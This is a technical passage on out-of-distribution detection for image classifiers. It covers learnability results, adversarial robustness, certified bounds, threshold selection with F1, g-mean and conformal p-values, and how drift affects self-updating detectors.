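Pretraining data can matter as much as size. Across 54 networks, MSP's AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, then varied more. AUROC jumped for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which ImageNet-OOD was drawn from, because those networks had already learned about the supposedly new classes.

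Density models estimate how common an image is among ID images, but the probability that an image is OOD also depends on how common it is among OOD images. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, ID values come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred correctly on 0 has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the ID values terribly but raises its AUROC towards 0.921, because it then rejects the largest values first.

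The bad model outperforms the accurate one only because the OOD values happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. An accurate density is therefore not always the best detector, but a developer who cannot foresee the OOD data might still prefer one.

For ResNet-50 features, replacing the estimated covariance matrix with increasingly crude ones made the density model worse but steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD. An image generator trained on ImageNet detected plants fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct from noisy copies without having trained on them. The likelihood of an image also depends on details that may not matter. If a dataset has equally many pictures of dogs and cats, but 1,000 dog breeds and only 10 cat breeds, each dog breed is much rarer,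 so a picture of a dog can get a lower likelihood than a picture of a cat.

### When ID data is enough

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when a method trained only on ID data can succeed. It considers a collection of possible ID and OOD distributions and a set of rules that the method may choose from. Detection is *learnable* if the method's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule as the amount of ID data grows, at a rate that holds for every case in the collection.

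No method can separate ID from OOD images for every distribution, because the two may overlap. Suppose 10% of ID images and 50% of OOD images fall into a group whose members cannot be told apart, and all other images are easy to classify. The table shows the share of all inputs that the monitor handles wrongly.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Accept the group | Reject the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
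| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The monitor should accept the group in the first row and reject it in the second, but the ID training data is the same in both cases.

Fang and colleagues proved that even when safe and unsafe distributions do not overlap, ordinary neural networks cannot learn detection for every such pair if there are infinitely many possible inputs. With finitely many inputs, a large enough network can succeed. Digital images are finite in number, but even a small CIFAR-10 photograph can take $256^{3072}$ different values, and no realistic training set could cover enough of them without further assumptions.

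*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the difficulty remains even if nobody has to choose a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked what happens if the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. They found that detection is still impossible if the only assumption is that ID and OOD images occupy separate regions. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But some additional assumptions make detection possible:

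| What the developer can assume, besides separate regions | Learnable with enough data? | Does one amount of data suffice for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the regions | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly the ID or OOD density changes | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID region, with no ID probability concentrated on sets of zero volume | Yes | No |

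If every OOD image is more than $\tau$ away from every ID image, the monitor can simply accept images within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. It will never accept an OOD image, and it will reject fewer ID images as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues also showed that nearest-neighbour detection can work under a similar assumption if the input space is bounded and closed.

The guarantee holds only if the minimum distance exists in the space the monitor uses. Dogs and cats differ in their pixels, but the three-class network gave them overlapping features, so a distance score on those features loses the guarantee. The theorems also concern the worst case, so a score can work well on the OOD images a particular classifier encounters even if it would fail on others.

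Fang and colleagues give a more general condition that is both necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the input space is bounded. For each ID distribution, some rule must come close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Near-OOD images may violate this condition because they can overlap with ID images. Garov and Chaudhuri's density assumptions cover some near-OOD cases, but developers can seldom verify those assumptions for real photographs.

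### Deliberately altered images

An unsafe image is harder to detect if someone chose it to lower the rejection score. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee photograph shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. The classifier correctly had low confidence in its label for the original photograph, but tiny changes to the pixels could make its confidence high.

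MSP can also fail on altered images of known classes. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained on altered images. The table gives accuracy with no rejection, and accuracy among accepted predictions when the threshold rejects at most 5% of correct predictions. Here "unsafe" means wrong. *True confidence* is the probability of the true class, which ConfidNet tries to estimate.

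| Training | Test images | No rejection | Rejection by MSP | Rejection by true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unaltered | 95.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Normal | Altered | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| On altered images | Unaltered | 82.7% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| On altered images | Altered | 53.6% | 57.2% | 88.8% |

MSP gave the normal network no protection because the network assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. True confidence would have worked well, but calculating it requires the true label.

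### Certified bounds

Testing many altered images can't prove that a monitor will reject every possible altered image. A *certified bound* is a mathematical upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image within a specified distance of a given image. If this limit is below the confidence needed for acceptance, the monitor will reject all those images.

One way to calculate the limit is *interval bound propagation*:

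1. Replace each pixel value with a range, such as the original value plus or minus 0.01.
2. For each layer, calculate the lowest and highest outputs that these ranges allow.
3. Use the ranges of the logits to find the highest possible confidence.

For example, if $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a-b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The final limit may be much higher than any confidence the network can reach, because the calculation combines worst cases that may not occur together. Developers therefore train the network to keep these limits low.

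*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* introduced GOOD, a method that achieved such guarantees with almost no loss of CIFAR-10 accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduced ProoD, which combined these guarantees with high accuracy and detected ordinary OOD images about as well as outlier exposure.

A certificate covers only small changes to one image. An unrelated out-of-distribution image may still receive high confidence without any alteration. Certified methods also do not guarantee that an altered image of a known class will get the right label. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), they did worse than training on altered images when pixels could change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of their full range.

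### Coupled scores

Pang and colleagues combine two confidence scores to separate right predictions from wrong ones under stated conditions. Their method starts from true confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. When the predicted class has a probability above one half, true confidence equals that probability if the prediction is right and is below one half if it is wrong.

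A small additional network estimates the missing information. If $p_{\max}$ is the largest softmax probability and $A(x)$ is the additional network's output, between 0 and 1, the *rectified confidence* is

$$R(x) = p_{\max}(x)\,A(x)$$

The ideal output, $A^*(x)$, is the true class's probability divided by $p_{\max}(x)$. It equals 1 for a correct prediction. Suppose the additional network's error is at most $\xi/2$, for some $\xi$ from 0 up to but not including 1, and the monitor accepts only predictions with

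$$p_{\max}(x) > \frac{1}{2-\xi}$$

Then $R(x)$ is above one half for every correct prediction that passes the first threshold and below one half for every wrong one. With $\xi = 0.5$, for example, the additional network can be off by up to 0.25, and the first threshold is about 67%. If a prediction with 80% confidence is right, $R$ is at least $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. If it is wrong, the true class has at most 20% confidence, so $R$ is at most $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

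The separation also holds for altered images, but only when the additional network is accurate enough. A monitor cannot check this because the network's error depends on the true label. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, only about half of the altered images met the conditions for separation. It is also hard to control how many correct predictions the two thresholds reject together.

Pang and colleagues measured a small gain over ordinary confidence when they used rectified confidence as the only rejection score. On altered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy among accepted predictions rose from 57.3% to 58.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.776. They also tested alterations chosen to fool both the classifier and the score. These had to be about 2.6 times as large as alterations that fooled only the classifier, but fooling both the classifier and an energy-based monitor required almost the same increase.

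## Choosing a threshold for inputs not foreseen

To reject unsafe predictions with a score, the developer has to set a threshold before the unforeseen inputs arrive. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the test images, but not where it lies or whether it would also suit another kind of unsafe input.

The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) data. With 1,000 held-out ID images, it is the 950th lowest score. This method needs no unsafe examples and keeps the share of ID images rejected at about 5%, but it does not control the share of unsafe predictions accepted. Dang and colleagues found no earlier study of how to choose thresholds for monitors in general, so they tested several methods, counting a prediction as unsafe if it was wrong.

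### F1 and g-mean

A developer with examples of both safe and unsafe predictions can search for a threshold. The search sorts the predictions by score, tries a threshold at each position and keeps the one that does best on some measure. Two common measures are built from recall (the share of unsafe predictions refused), precision (the share of refusals that are unsafe) and specificity (the share of safe predictions accepted):

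$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \cdot \text{specificity}}$$

The table shows both applied to the invented test used earlier to explain AUROC, which had 100 safe and 100 unsafe predictions. The last column shows the results if there were 2,000 unsafe predictions with the same spread of scores.

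| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | g-mean | F1, 100 unsafe | F1, 2,000 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Refuse everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

When most examples are unsafe, a monitor that refuses everything has nearly perfect precision and perfect recall, so its F1 score is high. But its g-mean is zero, and the g-mean does not depend on how many examples are safe or unsafe.

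### Tuning with and without the threat

Dang and colleagues tested four methods (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor) on a DenseNet and a ResNet, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, for a total of 24 monitors. They tested each monitor on nine threats, one at a time, of the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' experiment: three sets of new-class images, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks. They chose each threshold on one of four tuning sets and evaluated it on half of the ID test images and half of the images from the target threat. The tuning sets contained none of the evaluation images.

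| Tuning set | What it assumes the developer knows |
|---|---|
| ID images only | No threats |
| ID images and the target threat | The exact threat to come |
| ID images and the other eight threats | Some threats, but not the one to come |
| ID images and all nine threats | The threat to come, among others |

In 116 of the 864 runs, choosing thresholds by F1 led the monitor to reject every evaluation image. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions in the tuning sets. They therefore tried two remedies. One was to copy examples of the rarer kind before calculating F1, and the other was to use g-mean instead of F1. With both remedies, the experiment produced 1,728 outcomes.

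Thresholds worked best when the developer knew the threat in advance. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the thresholds worse, and with those eight included, also including the target threat made no significant difference. When the developer did not know the threat, tuning on other threats helped with thresholds chosen by balanced F1 and hurt with those chosen by g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better option for each tuning set: ID images alone with g-mean, and ID images plus other threats with balanced F1. The first did better when judged by g-mean, and the two did equally well when judged by F1. Using ID images alone with g-mean is therefore the better choice, and it also spares the developer the work of collecting threats.

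The tuning set of other threats always included two of the same type as the target (for example, two other attacks when the target was an attack), so the test was fairly generous. A set restricted to closely related threats might do better, but this was not tested.

Thresholds chosen by g-mean gave higher recall, F1 and g-mean than those chosen by the 95% recipe, but lower precision and specificity.

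The statistical tests show which method consistently performs better, but not by how much. The experiment also used only tiny images and older convolutional networks, so it is unclear how well the ranking holds for transformers or ordinary-sized images.

### Why unrelated threats mislead

In one example of what goes wrong, the monitor uses Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the target threat is FGSM, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly to increase the classifier's error. The AUROC on the evaluation images is 0.848 in every row because only the threshold changes.

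| Tuning set | Measure | Errors refused | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | Balanced F1 | 97% | 55% |
| ID and target | Balanced F1 | 91% | 68% |
| ID and others | Balanced F1 | 94% | 65% |
| ID only | g-mean | 91% | 68% |
| ID and target | g-mean | 88% | 71% |
| ID and others | g-mean | 61% | 84% |

A mixture of threats spreads out the rejection scores of both correct and incorrect predictions. Some odd-looking images get high scores even though the network labels them correctly, and some barely altered images get low scores even though it labels them wrongly. Optimizing g-mean raised the threshold so that fewer of the odd but correct images were rejected, while optimizing F1 lowered it so that more of the low-scoring errors were caught. The evaluation images had a much narrower spread of scores, so both thresholds were poorly placed for them.

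About a quarter of the predictions in this test were wrong. With g-mean, the error rate among accepted predictions was about 4% when the developer tuned the threshold on ID images alone and 13% when the other threats were added. Dang and colleagues picked this case because the thresholds differed greatly, so typical differences are smaller. Tuning on ID images alone probably worked well here because FGSM images look so much like the originals.

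### Counting plankton

Even the good thresholds in that example refuse about 30% of correct predictions, which would be unacceptable in many systems. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, studied a use where such refusals are harmful. Biologists use image classifiers to estimate how common each kind of plankton is, and the pictures also contain unfamiliar organisms, bubbles and fibres. Here "unsafe" means the class is unknown.

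Their error measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares of each class, with all refused images counted in one "unknown" class. Suppose a sample is 60% copepods, 30% water fleas and 10% unknown. If a monitor refuses all the unknowns and a third of the copepods, the estimated shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the error is 0.20. The table gives the average error with MSP on three datasets.

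| Rule for choosing the threshold | Baltic zooplankton | Baltic phytoplankton | Swiss lake plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known organisms | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Best F1 | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Refuse 95% of unknowns | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Lowest error on simulated samples | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

MSP's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.92 on all three datasets, yet two of the threshold rules gave very poor estimates. On the zooplankton, the threshold with the best F1 accepted only 43% of the known organisms, and a biologist could easily mistake the low counts for a collapse of common species.

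The last rule combines validation images into artificial samples of 500 and keeps the threshold with the lowest average error across them. It helps only if those samples resemble the real ones. In one test, 10% of the images in the validation samples were unknown, but 71% in the test samples were, and the thresholds worked poorly on the test samples. The rule also did worse than simpler ones when bubbles and fibres, which were missing from the validation samples, made up 20% or 40% of the test samples. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' finding that examples of unsafe inputs help if they resemble the ones the classifier will later receive.

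The 95% recipe was a sound default for plankton but did worse than g-mean in the earlier experiment. These results seem to conflict because the two studies count different things. The g-mean gives recall and specificity equal weight, however rare unsafe inputs are. But if 90% of images are safe, refusing another tenth of the safe ones affects nine times as many images as accepting another tenth of the unsafe ones. The 95% recipe is therefore the better starting point when unsafe inputs are rare and refusals are a serious burden, while g-mean is better when a missed error is much worse than a needless refusal. A developer who can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake can use the cost-based rule instead.

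### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

A small change to the 95% recipe turns it into a guarantee. Suppose a developer has $n$ held-out ID images and will tolerate a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Take nine images with scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.71, and let $\alpha$ be 20%. Then $k = 8$ and the threshold is 0.40. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, which happens 20% of the time.

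*Conformal p-values* express the same idea for each image:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A new image's p-value depends on how many held-out images look at least as suspicious. A new image with a score of 0.30 has a p-value of 0.3, and one with a score of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.2. Refusing every image with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ gives the same decisions as the threshold. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out images.

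The guarantee holds for any score, provided that the new ID images and the held-out ones come from the same source. Like the guarantee that Bomatter and colleagues proved for their method, it does not limit how many OOD images are missed. A random score would satisfy it by refusing 5% of ID images, but would accept 95% of OOD images.

The promise about ID images also has limits. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that it holds on average over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn. The rate for one particular set varies around $\alpha$ with a standard deviation of

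$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}}$$

if no scores tie and $(n+1)\alpha$ is a whole number. For $\alpha = 5\%$, that is 2.2 percentage points with 99 images and 0.7 with 999. Nearly half of all developers end up with a rate above 5%, though usually not by much if they hold out enough images. Bates and colleagues constructed adjusted p-values that stay valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 95%. The price is that the monitor may detect fewer OOD images.

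Most refusals can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and $\alpha$ is 5%, the monitor refuses about 495 ID images. Even if it catches all 100 OOD images, 83% of its refusals are false alarms. When images arrive in batches, the developer can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values in the batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and refuses the images with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the refusals at or below $\alpha$, again on average over held-out sets.

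Testing whether a batch contains any OOD images is harder, because the p-values all depend on the same held-out images. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. With three times as many new images as held-out ones, its false-alarm rate is about 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of image. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives a simple example from object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and labels them. Half the boxes are small and half are large. The rejection scores of known objects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones. Unknown objects score 2 points higher in both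 groups.

| | One threshold | One threshold per size |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, small boxes | 10% | 5% |
| False alarms, large boxes | 0% | 5% |
| Unknown objects caught, small boxes | 76% | 64% |
| Unknown objects caught, large boxes | 0% | 64% |

Ranking each box only against known boxes of its own size also raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92, because it removes a difference in scores unrelated to novelty. The conformal guarantee then holds separately for each size group. However, the guarantee requires held-out images comparable to the new ones, and the researchers warn that images used to train the detector may not be comparable.

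The best threshold can also differ between known classes. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label each pixel in pictures of mouse liver as healthy or as one of several known lesions. They used a Mahalanobis score to flag tissue that fitted none of these classes. A single threshold suited healthy tissue but wrongly flagged 28.1% of known-lesion pixels as unknown. With a threshold for each predicted class, this fell to 3.6%, but the share of unknown abnormalities labelled as known lesions rose from 0.7% to 10.5%. These changes are partly due to the class thresholds being more lenient overall, as they accepted 99.6% of the tuning pixels while the single threshold accepted 98.6%. The trade-off suits this task because a pathologist will look at any area labelled abnormal, whether the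 lesion is marked as known or unknown. The network labelled only 0.16% of abnormal tissue as healthy with class thresholds, compared with 0.20% with the single threshold.

Splitting the held-out images by class leaves fewer for each class. Karzanov and Detyniecki calculated a conformal p-value for each class and used the largest. This worked well on coloured digits, where each class had about 600 held-out images and AUROC reached 0.989. On dog breeds, with fewer than 1,400 training images in total, AUROC was 0.500 for two versions of their method and 0.024 for a third. They suspect that the small held-out sets made the p-values too coarse. Coarse p-values produce ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5, so this could explain the 0.500. It could not explain the 0.024, which means that the third version almost always scored unfamiliar breeds as more normal than known ones.

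### When the known images drift

Conformal guarantees fail if the ID images change after the developer sets the threshold. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this in 96 settings with image, text and document networks. Thresholds set on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced a rate of 19.4% on test data. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of only 0.42 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase.

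Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between training and test data. In standard benchmarks, though, both sets come from the same source, so part of the gap probably arose because the detector was fitted to the training examples. Thresholds set on held-out test data had a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. Setting the threshold on held-out images therefore solves that part of the problem, but it does not account for a later change of camera or season.

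A developer could reset the threshold using recent inputs, but these are unlabelled and some may be OOD. Balachandran estimates an upper limit on the OOD share and flags correspondingly fewer inputs. If the limit is 20% and the target false-alarm rate is 10%, the monitor flags at most the top 8% of recent scores. At least 80% of the inputs are ID, so even if every flagged input were ID, the false-alarm rate would be at most 8/80, or 10%. With an extra margin for chance, this method kept the rate below 10% in all 1,695 cases with clear drift and few OOD inputs. In the median case, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a monitor with a threshold set on labelled test data.

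Some loss is unavoidable without labels. If scores rise, the known inputs may have changed, or OOD inputs that resemble the most unusual known ones may have arrived. The unlabelled scores can be identical in both cases, so the monitor has to set the same threshold. Balachandran proved that a monitor which keeps its false-alarm rate at $\alpha$ in the first case can catch at most a share

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

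of the OOD inputs in the second, where $\pi$ is the OOD share. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\pi = 5\%$, the limit is 69%.

### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors store new inputs while in use to adapt to change. One type stores the inputs that look most unfamiliar and treats similar inputs as suspicious. If it stores a fixed share of every batch, it also stores known inputs whenever a batch contains no OOD ones. Similar known inputs then look more suspicious, so the detector stores more of them.

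Balachandran measured this feedback. If a share $\rho$ of the memory is wrong, the next stored input is wrong with a probability of about $0.05 + 0.945\rho$. The memory settles where this probability equals $\rho$, at $0.05/0.055$, or about 91%. In the experiments, when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the supposedly OOD memory consisted of known inputs. AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates, and 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. Detectors that stored familiar-looking inputs instead lost only about 0.03.

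The feedback stops if the detector decides what to store by comparing each input with a fixed set of known examples instead of its own memory. This kept the share of wrong entries in memory at or below 11% in the main tests, but the cleaner memory did not improve detection. Adding thousands of correctly identified known inputs changed AUROC by less than 0.005. On these networks, a developer would lose almost no detection performance by leaving the score fixed and updating only the threshold.
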